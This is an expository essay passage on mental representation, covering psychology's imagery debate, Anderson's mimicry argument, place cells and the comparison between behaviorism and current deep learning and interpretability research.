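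In psychology, the reply's practical side matters more than its logical side. The hypothesis that a rat's brain contains a map gives researchers a reason to record from one part of the brain rather than another, which a list of what rats do in mazes does not. Whether such a hypothesis leads to further findings depends on whether it is right, and two of the best-known hypotheses of cognitive psychology had very different results.

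### Grammatical steps in the mind

Chomsky's 1957 grammar derived complicated sentences from simple ones by steps called transformations. "The dog chased the cat" needs no optional step. "The cat was chased by the dog" needs the passive step, "The dog didn't chase the cat" needs the negative step, and "The cat wasn't chased by the dog" needs both. In the early 1960s George Miller and other psychologists asked whether people carry out these steps when they use a sentence. If so, sentences with more steps should be harder to process. This idea became known as the *derivational theory of complexity*.

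The first results were encouraging. Miller and Kathryn McKean timed people as they transformed sentences and found that making a sentence both passive and negative took roughly as long as the two changes added together. In 1965 Harris Savin and Ellen Perchonock had people remember a sentence together with a list of unrelated words. People recalled about five of the words after a simple active sentence and about three and a half after a negative passive one, as if each change took up room in memory.

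Other sentences were little or no harder to understand even though the grammar needed more steps to produce them. Dan Slobin found in 1966 that passives took hardly any extra time when only one reading made sense, as in "The flowers are being watered by the girl." Because flowers cannot water girls, people could apparently understand the sentence without undoing the passive. In the grammar of the time, "John swims faster than Bob" came from "John swims faster than Bob swims" by an extra step that deleted the last word, but people did not find the shorter sentence harder. Fodor, Bever and Garrett reviewed the evidence in 1974 and concluded that listeners recover the grammatical structure of a sentence, but probably not by carrying out the grammar's steps.

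The grammar still predicted which sentences English speakers would accept, but the claim about processes inside the speaker failed. MacCorquodale and Meehl had described this possibility in general terms. However, the experiments tested that claim together with the assumption that the mind carries out the grammar's steps one after another, each adding some time. Robert Berwick and Amy Weinberg argued in the 1980s that a mind able to do several steps at once could use a transformational grammar without taking longer over sentences with more steps. Joan Bresnan instead proposed a grammar that did not derive passives by transformation. The failure therefore counted strongly against a simple theory of how people process sentences and less strongly against any particular grammar.

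### Cells that respond to places

There was better evidence that the cognitive map was real. In 1971 John O'Keefe and Jonathan Dostrovsky recorded from individual cells in the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, while rats moved around on a platform. Of 76 cells, eight responded mainly when the rat was in a particular part of the platform. Researchers now call such cells *place cells*. In 1978 O'Keefe and Lynn Nadel published a book arguing that the hippocampus is the cognitive map. Delmore reports that they considered Tolman's maps good metaphors but claimed that their own exist in the brain.

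Later experiments supported the idea of a cognitive map. In 1993 Matthew Wilson and Bruce McNaughton recorded from many place cells at once and could estimate a rat's location from their activity alone. In 2005 May-Britt Moser, Edvard Moser and their colleagues reported cells in a neighboring region that fire at evenly spaced points across the floor, which could allow the map to represent distance.

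Experimenters have to interfere with the brain to find out whether animals use this information. In 1982 Richard Morris and colleagues put rats in a pool of cloudy water with a platform just below the surface. Rats with damage to the hippocampus had great difficulty learning where the hidden platform was, but they could swim to one they could see. In 2020 Nick Robinson and colleagues used light to activate small groups of place cells in mice running through a virtual corridor for a reward. Activating cells for the rewarded place made the mice more likely to behave as if they were there.

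This is far better evidence for a map than the maze with radiating paths gave, but it does not show that Tolman's rats used one in that maze. It also leaves open how much the brain's map resembles a paper one. Neighboring place cells do not stand for neighboring places. In 2017, Dmitriy Aronov, Rhino Nevers and David Tank trained rats to change the pitch of a sound with a joystick and found that some place cells responded to particular pitches. The hippocampus may keep track of many quantities besides location.

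A strict behaviorist could accept all of these results and still object to the word "representation." A place cell fires when the rat is in a certain place, other cells respond to it, and eventually the rat turns left. The behaviorist could ask whether the map is anything more than this chain of causes.

### What makes an internal state a representation?

Jerry Fodor thought the new representations were real. In *The Language of Thought* (1975), he argued that the brain contains symbols with meanings and that thinking consists of operations on them. One of his best-known arguments, which he published with Zenon Pylyshyn in 1988, starts from the claim that mental abilities come in groups. For example, anyone who can think that the dog chased the cat can also think that the cat chased the dog. This is easy to explain if people build both thoughts from the same parts, but puzzling if each thought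 is a separate habit.

Daniel Dennett gave a counterexample to the idea that every correct description of a thought corresponds to a symbol. A programmer might say that a chess program thinks it should get its queen out early. This description may be accurate and useful, although nothing in the program states that rule. The tendency comes from many other instructions working together.

Dennett's own view lies between realism and instrumentalism. In *Real Patterns* (1991) he argued that a pattern is real if someone can use it to describe or predict something more briefly than by listing every detail. A player who assumes that the program wants to win can predict many of its moves without following millions of operations, and could not do so if the pattern were imaginary. But very different causes can produce the same pattern of behavior. In 1981 Ned Block had imagined a lookup table, like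 Konigsberg's, that could hold a conversation. It would show the same pattern as a thinking person, but many philosophers find it hard to believe that it would have the same thoughts.

*Eliminativists* expect scientists to give up some or all of this vocabulary. Paul Churchland argued in 1981 that beliefs and desires may turn out to be like caloric, a fluid that physicists once used to explain heat. The theory gave useful predictions, but the fluid did not exist. Churchland still thought that patterns of activity across many neurons represent the world. Others are skeptical about representations of any kind and suggest that equations for how brain, body and surroundings affect one another could replace them. Such equations may explain how someone catches a ball that stays in view, but they are less promising for a rat that sets off toward food it cannot see. Nothing in front of the rat indicates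 where the food is, so something inside it apparently has to.

Frances Egan still speaks of mental representation, but in a weaker sense. In her view, set out at length in *Deflating Mental Representation* (2025), a theory of a mental process specifies the mathematical function that the brain computes. What the brain's states are *about* is a "gloss" we add to connect the mathematics to the ability we want to explain. Suppose certain cells compute where the light reaching the eye changes sharply. We say that they represent the edges of objects, because edges usually cause such changes. In a world where shadows usually caused them, the same cells would compute the same function, but we would say that they represent shadows.

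This explains why researchers can agree on what a circuit computes but disagree about what it represents. The drawback is that accuracy also becomes part of the gloss. If the content of a rat's map is only our way of describing the rat, it is not obvious how that content could explain why a rat with an accurate map found the food and one with an inaccurate map got lost.

In *Representation Reconsidered* (2007), William Ramsey argued that a state must do more than respond reliably to one thing and cause another to count as a representation. A gun's firing pin moves whenever somebody pulls the trigger and then sets off the cartridge, but saying that it represents the trigger explains nothing further. A map does count as a representation, because its user can work out a route on it and then follow that route on the ground. Ramsey concluded that some neuroscientists and neural network researchers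 have drifted back toward behaviorism without noticing, because they call any state that responds reliably a representation.

His demand is useful because it ties the word "representation" to a role that a state can fail to play. But it may count too many things as representations. Alex Morgan argued in 2014 that the internal clocks of plants mirror the cycle of day and night and guide the plant accordingly, so they seem to qualify, though few people would call them mental. Working scientists are also unsure where to draw the line. When Luis Favela and Edouard Machery surveyed more than 700 researchers for a 2023 study, many were unsure whether particular examples of brain activity were representations.

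Nicholas Shea's *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018) explains representation by what a system has succeeded at doing. A state represents a location if its relation to that location helps explain how the animal performs a task, such as getting to food. The relation may be a correlation, like a place cell's firing in one corner, or a shared structure, if the connections among place cells match the distances among places and the rat uses this match to choose a route. Evolution, learning or survival must have stabilized the task, which means that the animal keeps doing it partly because of its results. Skinner wanted to replace inner states with a history of reinforcement, but on Shea's account that history can help determine what an inner state represents.

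This account has the advantage of explaining mistakes. If a place cell for the north corner fires in the south corner and the rat turns the wrong way, the cell has misrepresented where the rat is, because the rat's earlier successes depended on the cell firing in the north. The usual objection is a thought experiment in which an exact duplicate of a trained rat comes into existence by chance. The duplicate would run to the food just as well, with the same cells firing, but it would have no history of success, so on Shea's account its cells would at first represent nothing. Shea accepts this. He thinks the duplicate would soon acquire representations as its behavior began to bring results. Until then, he thinks, we could explain what caused each of its movements but could not call any of them a success or a mistake.

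## Can behavior alone show which representation a system uses?

In the 1960s and 1970s, psychologists had few ways to watch a healthy person's brain at work, so they inferred its representations mostly from behavior. Response time was their most useful measure. They reasoned that a problem that requires more internal steps should take longer to solve.

In 1966 Saul Sternberg showed people between one and six digits, then a test digit, and asked whether it had been among them. Each extra digit in memory added about 38 milliseconds to the response time. Sternberg concluded that people compare the test digit with the remembered ones one at a time. They also seemed to continue after finding a match, because "yes" times rose as steeply as "no" times. If people had stopped at the match, "yes" times would have risen only about half as steeply, because they would have made about half as many comparisons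 on average. The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn called such data "relative complexity evidence" and, according to *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm*, considered it the main kind of evidence for choosing between computational theories of the mind.

### Turning objects in the mind

*Mental Rotation of Three-Dimensional Objects* (Shepard and Metzler, 1971) reported the best-known result of this kind. Eight adults each judged 1,600 pairs of line drawings. Every drawing showed ten cubes joined into an arm with three right-angled bends. Half the pairs showed the same object in different orientations, and the other half showed objects that were mirror images. Participants were supposed to pull a right-hand lever if the objects were the same and a left-hand lever if they were mirror images. Because mirror images have the same parts, nobody could answer by spotting a distinctive feature.

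The orientations differed by 0 to 180 degrees, in steps of 20. Some matching pairs differed by a rotation in the plane of the page, and others by a rotation in depth, like an object on a turntable turning to show a new side.

People took about one second to recognize a match when the orientations were the same, and four to six seconds when they differed by 180 degrees. In between, the time rose in a nearly straight line, by an average of about one second for every 60 degrees:

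time ≈ 1 second + angle / (60 degrees per second)

People took about three seconds to recognize that two drawings showed the same object turned by 120 degrees. Turns in depth took no longer than turns on the page. This is hard to explain if people rotate a flat copy of the drawing, because no flat rotation would make it match a drawing of the object turned in depth. All eight participants said they had imagined one object turning until it lined up with the other.

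People were at most 20 percent faster when they knew the axis and direction in advance, which suggests that little of the time went to deciding which way to turn the object.

Lynn Cooper later tested whether people who mentally rotate a shape pass through the orientations between the first and the last. She estimated how fast each person rotated shapes, asked them to start rotating one, and then showed a test shape either at the orientation they should have reached by then or at a different one. People responded quickly when the test shape was at the expected orientation, and more slowly the further it was from that orientation. This is good evidence against any theory in which people jump straight to the final orientation.

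### Pictures or descriptions?

The debate that followed was about the picture-like representations that some theorists use to explain the experience of seeing things in the mind. Nobody in the debate denied that people have this experience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Imagery* distinguishes the experience from the representations and notes that writers often confuse the two.

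Kosslyn defended picture-like representations in *On the Ontological Status of Visual Mental Images*. He compared a mental image to a cathode-ray tube display, which a computer generates from information stored in another form. In a simulation he built with Steven Shwartz, an image was a set of points in a two-dimensional space. In such a format, the distance between two parts of an image corresponds to the distance between those parts of the object.

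Pylyshyn and others thought that images are more like descriptions. A description of one of the cube arms might consist of statements such as "the end section has three cubes," "it meets the next section at a right angle" and "the whole arm is tilted by 60 degrees." Psychologists called these statements *propositions*. An English sentence and its French translation can express the same proposition, so a proposition is not itself a sentence of English.

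Kosslyn's evidence came largely from response times. People took longer to find a detail of an imagined animal when he told them to imagine the animal as small, as though the detail were hard to make out. In 1978 Kosslyn, Thomas Ball and Brian Reiser had people memorize a map of an island, focus on one landmark and imagine a black speck moving to another. People took longer when the landmarks were farther apart on the map.

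Pylyshyn replied that people know how long such things take in the world and reproduce those times when asked to imagine seeing them happen. If people imagined heavy objects speeding up more slowly than light ones, Pylyshyn (1979) argued, we would conclude that they know how heavy objects move, not that some images are heavier than others. He thought most imagery results had to be explained this way, by *tacit knowledge*, which people use but may not be able to state.

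Pylyshyn's explanation can be tested, because people should draw on different knowledge in a different task. In one study from his laboratory, people imagined a light going off at one place on a map and another coming on elsewhere. Their response times no longer rose with distance, as Pylyshyn would expect, since a light can come on anywhere without traveling there.

Tacit knowledge explains the island-scanning results better than the cube-rotation results. Kosslyn's group told people to imagine a moving speck, whereas Shepard and Metzler asked only whether two objects had the same shape. Pylyshyn could say that people chose to answer by imagining a real object turning, but he would then have to explain why they chose such a slow method.

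### Anderson's mimicry argument

The psychologist John Anderson had defended the view that mental images are stored as descriptions, but in *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery* (1978) he argued that behavior could not show which representation people use. A representation predicts no behavior until a theorist specifies the processes that create, change and use it. Two theories with different representations can therefore predict the same behavior if their processes make up for the difference.

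Anderson divided a model into three processes. E encodes a stimulus S as an internal state, T transforms that state into another, and D decides on a response. The response is therefore

R = D(T(E(S)))

Now suppose f is an *invertible* recoding, which means that it translates each state of the model into a different state of another kind, and that f⁻¹ translates it back without losing anything. A second model can then use the translated states:

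- It encodes with fE, which means E followed by f.
- It transforms with f T f⁻¹, which translates a state back, transforms it as the original model would and translates the result.
- It decides with D f⁻¹.

When these processes run one after another, each f⁻¹ cancels the f before it:

(D f⁻¹)(f T f⁻¹)(f E)(S) = D(T(E(S)))

The two models always give the same response. If the first model applies T six times, the second applies f T f⁻¹ six times, so they also go through the same number of steps. They take equally long if each step takes the same time in both.

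Anderson illustrated this with an experiment by Cooper and Shepard in which people judged whether a tilted letter was normal or mirror-reversed. Suppose the letter is an R tilted by 60 degrees and each step turns it by 10 degrees.

| Process | Picture-like model | Description-like model |
|---|---|---|
| Encode | Store a grid of filled and empty squares | List the lines, their lengths and angles, and "tilt: 60°" |
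| Transform (six times) | Turn the whole grid by 10° | Subtract 10° from the tilt |
| Decide | Compare with a stored grid of an upright R | Compare with a stored description of an upright R |

If the second model followed f T f⁻¹ literally, it would turn its list back into a grid, rotate the grid and write a new list. But only the tilt would change, so the model can subtract 10 from the tilt instead. Anderson thought this version was at least as plausible as the one with the grid.

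A defender of pictures could object that a list could go from 60 to 0 in a single step. Anderson answered that a grid could too, since a computer can rotate one by 180 degrees as easily as by 1. In both models, gradual turning is an extra assumption. He made the same point about small images. Kosslyn assumed that a mental picture has limited resolution, but someone who prefers descriptions can assume that people call up fewer propositions about an object when they imagine it small.

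The same problem arose outside imagery research. James Townsend had shown that the response times in Sternberg's digit experiments also fit a model in which people compare all the digits at once, if each comparison takes longer when there are more digits.

Anderson gave up hope that behavior would single out the one true model among those that survive testing, but he did not conclude that theories of the mind are untestable. Most models make wrong predictions, and an experiment that refutes one also refutes every model equivalent to it. Cooper's result refutes models that jump to the final orientation, whether they use grids or lists.

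### Replies to Anderson

Hayes-Roth (1978), in *Distinguishing theories of representation*, accepted that Anderson had proved a theorem but denied that it supported his conclusion. One of Hayes-Roth's objections was that an invertible function need not connect the states of two rival theories. Anderson's proof required such a function, so the disagreement is about how often real theories meet that condition. For example, a coarse grid image of a letter loses thin lines, while a short description such as "a tilted R" loses the style of lettering. Neither can be recovered from the other, and people using the grid should make different mistakes from people using the description. Anderson could add the style of lettering to the description, but then he would be defending a different theory.

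Hayes-Roth also denied that a description-like model deserves equal credit just for accommodating data that a picture-like model already explains. This is a strong objection to the general recipe, because nobody can write down f T f⁻¹ without first having T. A model built that way predicts nothing until somebody else has a theory, much like Craig's substitute for a theory with theoretical terms. The objection is weaker against the list with a tilt, which a theorist could have proposed without thinking of a grid. Anderson also pointed out that researchers had often felt that images implied a result they had not derived.

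Simplicity can also rule out some copies. Anderson agreed that if the simplest possible description-like model had to rebuild the grid at every step, that would be a reason to reject it. His proof guarantees only that some equivalent model exists, and that model may be extremely complicated.

Pylyshyn (1988), in *Rules and Representations*, answered Anderson by distinguishing two kinds of equivalence. Two theories are *weakly equivalent* if their mechanisms turn the same inputs into the same outputs. They are *strongly equivalent* only if they also specify the same internal process. Suppose one theory calculates a person's response time from an equation, while another predicts it from the number of operations the person carries out. Pylyshyn thought any psychologist would prefer the second, even if both always predicted correctly.

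Most psychologists probably would, but this does not help much with the letter, because both of Anderson's models take six steps and so both explain the time by the number of operations. Pylyshyn made a better, more general point. He argued that a claim about how the mind works can be true or false even if nobody yet knows how to test it, and that a question is not unanswerable just because an unknown rival theory might exist. He said this even though he and Kosslyn disagreed about the answer.

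### What brain imaging added

Anderson had allowed that evidence from the brain might settle the matter. He imagined a scientist finding a grid on the surface of the brain that matched a picture of an object. He said it would be unreasonable to doubt such an observation, but he thought it unlikely that anyone would make one.

Researchers later came closer than he expected. The primary visual cortex, the first part of the cortex to receive most signals from the eyes, is laid out like a distorted map of what a person sees. In 1995 Kosslyn and colleagues scanned people who were imagining objects at different sizes with their eyes closed, and found that the activity shifted along this map with the imagined size. In 2013 Anke Marit Albers and colleagues asked people to mentally rotate a striped pattern. A program trained on brain activity from people looking at real stripes could often identify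 the imagined orientation.

These findings show that imagining can involve some of the same map-like areas as seeing, but not that the rest of the brain uses the activity as a picture. Pylyshyn was still disputing the matter with Kosslyn, Giorgio Ganis and William Thompson in *Explaining mental imagery* (2003). One of his objections in those years was that the cortical map is flat, although people imagine objects in three dimensions, and Shepard and Metzler's volunteers mentally rotated them in depth as quickly as in the plane of the page.

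The evidence from interfering with the brain is mixed. In 1999 Kosslyn's group disrupted the primary visual cortex with magnetic pulses, and people became slower at comparing imagined stripes. But some patients who have lost most of this area still report vivid images and do well on imagery tests. The area seems to contribute to some imagery without being necessary for all of it.

### A table that holds a conversation

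Shepard and Metzler's data at least came from people, who presumably all solve the problem in similar ways. Ned Block's conversational lookup table is a more extreme example of how little behavior may reveal. Block imagined that programmers had written down every sensible typed conversation of up to an hour. A machine searches these for one that begins the same way as the current conversation, then types its next line. The programmers did all the thinking in advance. To keep response times from revealing the lookup, they could also store a suitable pause with each reply.

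Konigsberg's point that no behavioral test can expose such a table holds for any test of limited length, but only if the table can be as large as necessary. Suppose, for illustration, that the person can choose among a million sensible remarks at each turn. The table needs a reply for every possible sequence of remarks. After n turns, there are

(10⁶)ⁿ = 10⁶ⁿ

sequences. By the fourteenth turn this is 10⁸⁴, more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe.

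Block knew that nobody could build the machine. He was arguing against defining intelligence as the ability to behave intelligently, and an imaginary counterexample is enough to refute a definition. Such a counterexample is less useful against someone who wants to infer how an actual machine works. In 2007 the computer scientist Stuart Shieber argued that a conversation can be good evidence of intelligence if we also assume that the machine is not astronomically large.

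A language model with eight billion weights of 16 bits each stores 128 billion bits. On the same assumption about remarks, a table for two turns would need a trillion replies, which is more than the number of bits in the model. A model that converses sensibly about arbitrary topics must therefore use regularities in language. It may still have memorized many passages, and we cannot tell from its size which regularities it uses or how it represents them.

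### Recovering a network's geometry from its answers

Psychologists could only guess how closely their inferences matched the representations in people's heads. With a neural network, researchers can infer the internal organization from behavior and then look inside to check. Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues (2026), in *From Associations to Activations*, did this for eight language models with 7 to 14 billion weights.

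The study used 5,000 common English nouns and two tasks from psychology. In the *forced-choice* task, a model saw one noun with 16 others and picked the two most closely related to it. Each noun had 313 of these trials, so that it appeared once with every other noun. In the *free-association* task, the model produced any five words it associated with a given noun, and repeated this 126 times per noun. The models completed more than 17.5 million trials in total.

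For each task, the researchers treated two nouns as similar if they had led to similar responses. If a model tends to pick "leash" and "bark" for both "dog" and "puppy," then "dog" and "puppy" count as similar. The researchers also measured how similar the model's activations were for each pair of nouns, using the cosine of the angle between the two lists of activations. It is 1 if the lists point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. All these similarities together make up what the researchers called the model's *geometry*. They then calculated the correlation between the similarities inside the model and similarities from other sources, averaged over layers and models:

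| Source of similarities | Average correlation with the model's activations |
|---|---|
| Activations of the seven other models | 0.74 |
| The model's forced choices | 0.43 |
| FastText, an older set of word representations | 0.20 |
| The model's free associations | 0.18 |
| BERT, an older language model | 0.11 |

So behavior revealed some of the internal representation, but far from all of it. A correlation of 0.43 corresponds to about 18 percent of the variation in similarity. On average, only about one of a noun's five nearest neighbors in the activations was also among its five nearest neighbors in the forced choices. That is far above chance with 5,000 nouns, but it makes the choices a poor guide to which nouns are close together in the activations.

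The same models did both tasks, so the large difference between the results suggests that psychologists, too, could be misled by relying on one task. Schiekiera and colleagues attribute the difference to how much the responses overlap. Forced choice compares every noun with the same set of words, whereas free association allows any word, so two related nouns may share few responses. If the researchers had used only free association, they might have wrongly concluded that behavior reveals almost nothing about the models' geometry.

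Even a perfect behavioral test could not guarantee the right geometry, for the reason Anderson gave. Suppose a layer represents "dog" as (1, 0) and "cat" as (1, 1), so the cosine between them is about 0.71. A second network could multiply the second number by 10, giving (1, 0) and (1, 10), and divide it by 10 again in the next layer. It would produce the same outputs, but the cosine would be about 0.10. Success at recovering the geometry from behavior therefore depends partly on the kinds of solutions that training tends to find.

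The high correlation between models suggests that training often finds similar representations. The researchers also tried to predict a model's similarities among nouns they had held back. The other models' activations, together with FastText and BERT, accounted for 56.9 percent of the variation on average, and adding the model's own behavior raised this to 58.7 percent. The researchers suggest using forced choice on commercial models whose activations are not public. That would provide some information about a particular model, but these figures suggest that a researcher would learn more about its geometry from other models' activations, at least if those models resemble it as closely as these eight resemble one another.

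## Is deep learning research where psychology was in the 1950s?

When researchers can't tell from a network's behavior what it represents, they can look inside it. Two recent papers argue that most of the field has seen little need to do this, and they compare the field to psychology before the cognitive revolution.

### The published arguments

Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, write mainly about *mechanistic interpretability*, the attempt to work out what a trained network represents and which operations it performs. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

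1. Behaviorists assumed that they could explain human behavior by stimuli and responses alone.
2. They failed to explain how people learn language, solve problems and keep things in mind, so psychologists turned to representations.
3. Most deep learning researchers assume that they can explain a network's abilities and risks by studying only its behavior.
4. Researchers now have methods for finding representations and operations inside networks.

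Davies and Khakzar conclude that deep learning may be ready for its own cognitive revolution. But if psychologists turned to cognitive psychology because behaviorist explanations had failed, the argument needs the further premise that studying behavior has also failed to explain something important about neural networks.

The third premise has little support in the paper. Davies and Khakzar cite two works for it, a critique of benchmarks and an article on the difference between a language model's command of grammar and its ability to reason. Neither surveys what researchers in the field do.

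The history of interpretability that Davies and Khakzar describe also differs from psychology's, because two ways of interpreting networks appeared at about the same time, in the early 2010s. Some researchers made *saliency maps*, which mark the pixels that most affect a network's answer. Others looked for the images that activate a particular unit. Davies and Khakzar call saliency maps behaviorist because the maps relate outputs to inputs, and say this approach attracted more attention at first. But they consider the two approaches complementary.

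Konigsberg writes about how researchers evaluate AI systems:

1. In 1950 Alan Turing proposed replacing the question of whether machines can think with a test of whether people can tell a machine's conversation from a person's. This made behavior sufficient evidence of intelligence.
2. AI researchers inherited this rule. Their benchmarks, which are standard sets of problems, record only whether a system's outputs are correct.
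3. Different mechanisms, such as reasoning and memorization, can produce the same outputs.
4. Whether a system reasons or understands depends on its mechanism.

Konigsberg concludes that benchmark scores alone cannot show that a system reasons or understands.

The claim about inheritance is the weakest part. Konigsberg says that researchers absorbed Turing's rule without anyone openly defending it, which makes the claim hard to check. Benchmarks also have a more ordinary explanation. In the 1980s DARPA, the US military's research agency, began scoring the speech recognition systems it paid for on shared test data. Its managers wanted to know which systems worked, and they didn't need an opinion about thinking for that.

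In 1923, the psychologist Edwin Boring said that intelligence is whatever intelligence tests measure. Konigsberg thinks AI researchers make the same mistake when they label a benchmark "reasoning" and then treat a high score as evidence of reasoning.

Turing answered the fourth premise in his reply to the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson, who had said in 1949 that a machine would equal a brain only if it could write a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it felt. Turing replied that we cannot check other people's feelings either. Konigsberg points out that we have more evidence about people than their behavior, because we know they have nervous systems and childhoods like our own. A conversation that is good evidence of understanding in a person can therefore be weaker evidence in a machine.

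Konigsberg's main example is a good argument for better behavioral tests, which is a narrower conclusion than his. In 2023 Freda Shi and colleagues added an irrelevant sentence to school math problems, and the accuracy of the language models they tested fell, in some conditions by more than 20 percentage points. Konigsberg says that researchers had to step outside the behavioral framework to discover this weakness. But they only changed the questions and scored the answers, as a behaviorist could have done.

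### How behaviorist is the field?

Some current theories of deep learning fit the description well. A *generalization bound* is a mathematical guarantee about how well a trained network will perform on new data. In one of the simplest versions, with probability at least 1 − δ,

error on new data ≤ error in training + √((ln M + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

where n is the number of independent training examples and M is the number of different networks that training could have produced. A network with eight billion weights of 16 bits each has M = 2^(128 billion), so ln M is about 89 billion. With a billion examples the square root is about 6.7. An error rate can never exceed 1, so a guarantee that it is below 6.7 is worthless. Theorists call such a bound *vacuous*, and *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) attributes the problem largely to the immense number of weights.

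Theorists have found better bounds, but some of these cover only simplified networks. According to *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025), one well-known bound applies to a version of Llama 2 compressed to two bits per weight, and may not hold for the original. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) reports a bound of 14.8 bits per token for GPT-2 Small. Guessing at random among the model's 50,257 tokens gives an error of 15.6 bits, so the bound guarantees that the model does slightly better than random guessing. The model's measured error was 7.4 bits. The calculation involves a dictionary of 24,576 features. It seems more like Hull's equation than like a map, because it appears to depend on how many of the features the model uses and not on what any of them stands for.

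*Scaling laws* relate a model's performance to the amount of data or computation used to train it. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) fits an S-shaped curve for the benchmark score that developers can expect to reach by further training a model that used a given amount of computation. The curve's calibration error, the gap between its stated and actual reliability, was 2.2 percent on data outside the range used to fit it.

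Benchmark forecasters often summarize many scores by one number. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combines benchmarks of very different difficulty into a single series of capability scores, long enough to use for forecasting and for detecting when progress speeds up. The idea comes from psychological testing. In the simplest model of this kind, the probability of a correct answer is

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

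so a system whose ability equals a problem's difficulty solves it half the time. "Ability" here is an intervening variable and describes nothing inside the system.

Other theorists study *feature learning*, or how a network comes to represent useful properties of its inputs. Dhruva Karkada and colleagues (2025) worked out the mathematics of training for a close approximation of word2vec, a simple network that represents each word as a list of numbers. They could calculate the final representations from how often words occur near each other in the training text. The network learns directions in the space of representations one at a time. When they used Wikipedia as the text, the most important directions corresponded to recognizable topics. This theory starts from the training history, as a behaviorist would, but it predicts a representation.

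In mechanistic interpretability, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) studied how a language model writes rhyming couplets and found that internal features for candidate rhyme words were active before the model began the second line. Lashley had inferred this kind of preparation in people from their slips of the tongue.

The interest in representations is also decades old. David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularized the modern method of training networks in a 1986 paper, *Learning Representations by Back-Propagating Errors*. One of their networks learned the relationships within an English family and an Italian one, such as who was whose aunt. Each person had a separate input unit, so nothing in the input indicated nationality or age. After training, one internal unit distinguished the English people from the Italians, another responded to a person's generation,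 and a third responded to the branch of the family. Hinton also tested the network on four facts he had left out of training. It got all four right in one run and three in another.

In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) call for a theory of training that covers both performance and hidden representations. They expect it mostly to predict averages and other coarse statistics, and to complement mechanistic interpretability as physics complements biology. The field is therefore roughly behaviorist in its use of benchmarks, but mostly not in its research on how networks work. No behaviorist orthodoxy stops researchers from publishing on representations, though they may still rely too much on behavior.

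### Did psychology have a revolution?

The comparison also assumes the usual history of psychology, which Leahey (1992) rejects in *The Mythical Revolutions of American Psychology*. That history borrows from Thomas Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). In Kuhn's account, scientists in a mature field share a *paradigm*, a set of basic commitments. Results they cannot explain pile up until there is a crisis, and a new paradigm replaces the old one.

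Leahey argues that behaviorism was never a paradigm in this sense. Behaviorists disagreed about whether consciousness belonged in psychology and whether theories should include intervening variables, which are questions a paradigm is supposed to settle. He also finds few results that forced anyone to change. In 1971 the psychologist David Palermo listed some, beginning with Kuenne's finding that children's choices differed from those of other animals. But by then stimulus-response theorists could explain such results with covert responses. When Baars interviewed psychologists who had lived through the change, they talked about good experiments but not about results that behaviorists couldn't explain.

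Leahey thinks people began to call this quiet change a revolution only after 1965, because graduate students were reading Kuhn. The change was also hardly international. When George Miller attacked behaviorists in a talk at Oxford in 1963, he puzzled his audience. He later learned that there were only three behaviorists in England and that none of them had attended.

Leahey sets a high standard for a revolution, and a slow change without a crisis could still be a precedent for AI. His account of the causes matters more, because he attributes the change mainly to ideas from outside psychology, especially from computer science. Psychologists could use ideas from computing to describe internal processes precisely, and information theory to measure how much a person could take in. In 1956 Miller reported that people could reliably identify only about six pitches, or roughly 2.5 bits of information,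 however many the experimenter used.

Failed predictions mattered too, since Lashley's and Chomsky's arguments were about behavior that existing theories could not explain. But the timing partly supports Leahey. The devaluation experiment, perhaps the clearest evidence that rats know what their actions produce, dates from 1981, well after most experimental psychologists had changed their approach. If new tools caused much of the shift, the history is weaker evidence that input-output theories of networks will fail, and better evidence that researchers adopt representation-level theories once they can build and test them.

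Leahey also traces several traditions that continued side by side, including one from John Locke through Tolman to cognitive psychology and another from the British associationists through Edward Thorndike and Hull to neural networks. On his account, today's networks descend from the theories that the cognitive revolution supposedly defeated.

### What became of conditioning theory

Hull's tradition was still active in the late 1960s, when Leon Kamin trained rats to expect a shock after a noise, then presented the noise and a light together before the shock. The rats learned little about the light, even though it had occurred together with the shock several times. This effect, called *blocking*, was a problem for Guthrie's view that occurring together is enough for learning.

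In 1972 Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner explained blocking with a rule that makes learning depend on surprise:

ΔV = α(λ − ΣV)

V is the strength of the association between one stimulus and the outcome, and ΔV is its change on a trial. λ is the most that the outcome can support, α is a learning rate, and ΣV adds up the strengths of all the stimuli present. Suppose food follows a light on the first trial, and a light and a tone together on the second. With λ = 1 and α = 0.5, the strengths are:

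| Trial | Stimuli | ΣV before food | λ − ΣV | V of light after | V of tone after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | light | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | light and tone | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

Without the first trial, the tone would have gained 0.5 instead of 0.25. After many trials with the light alone, the light would predict the food almost perfectly, and the tone would gain almost nothing.

The rule is closely related to the training of neural networks. If the error is ½(λ − ΣV)², the fastest way to reduce it is to change the V of every stimulus present in proportion to λ − ΣV. Engineers Bernard Widrow and Marcian Hoff had published essentially the same rule in 1960 for adjusting the weights of a simple network. The 1986 training method extends the idea to networks with several layers.

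Rescorla and Wagner's rule treats a trial as a single event, so it cannot explain why a light becomes attractive after it has merely preceded a tone that predicts food. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto solved this in the 1980s with *temporal-difference learning*, in which the learner revises its prediction from moment to moment. The prediction error is

δ = r + γV(next) − V(now)

where r is the reward at that moment, V is now the total reward the learner expects from a situation, and γ discounts later rewards. The tone's value can take the place of food as the thing the light predicts. Programs that use this method have learned to play backgammon and video games.

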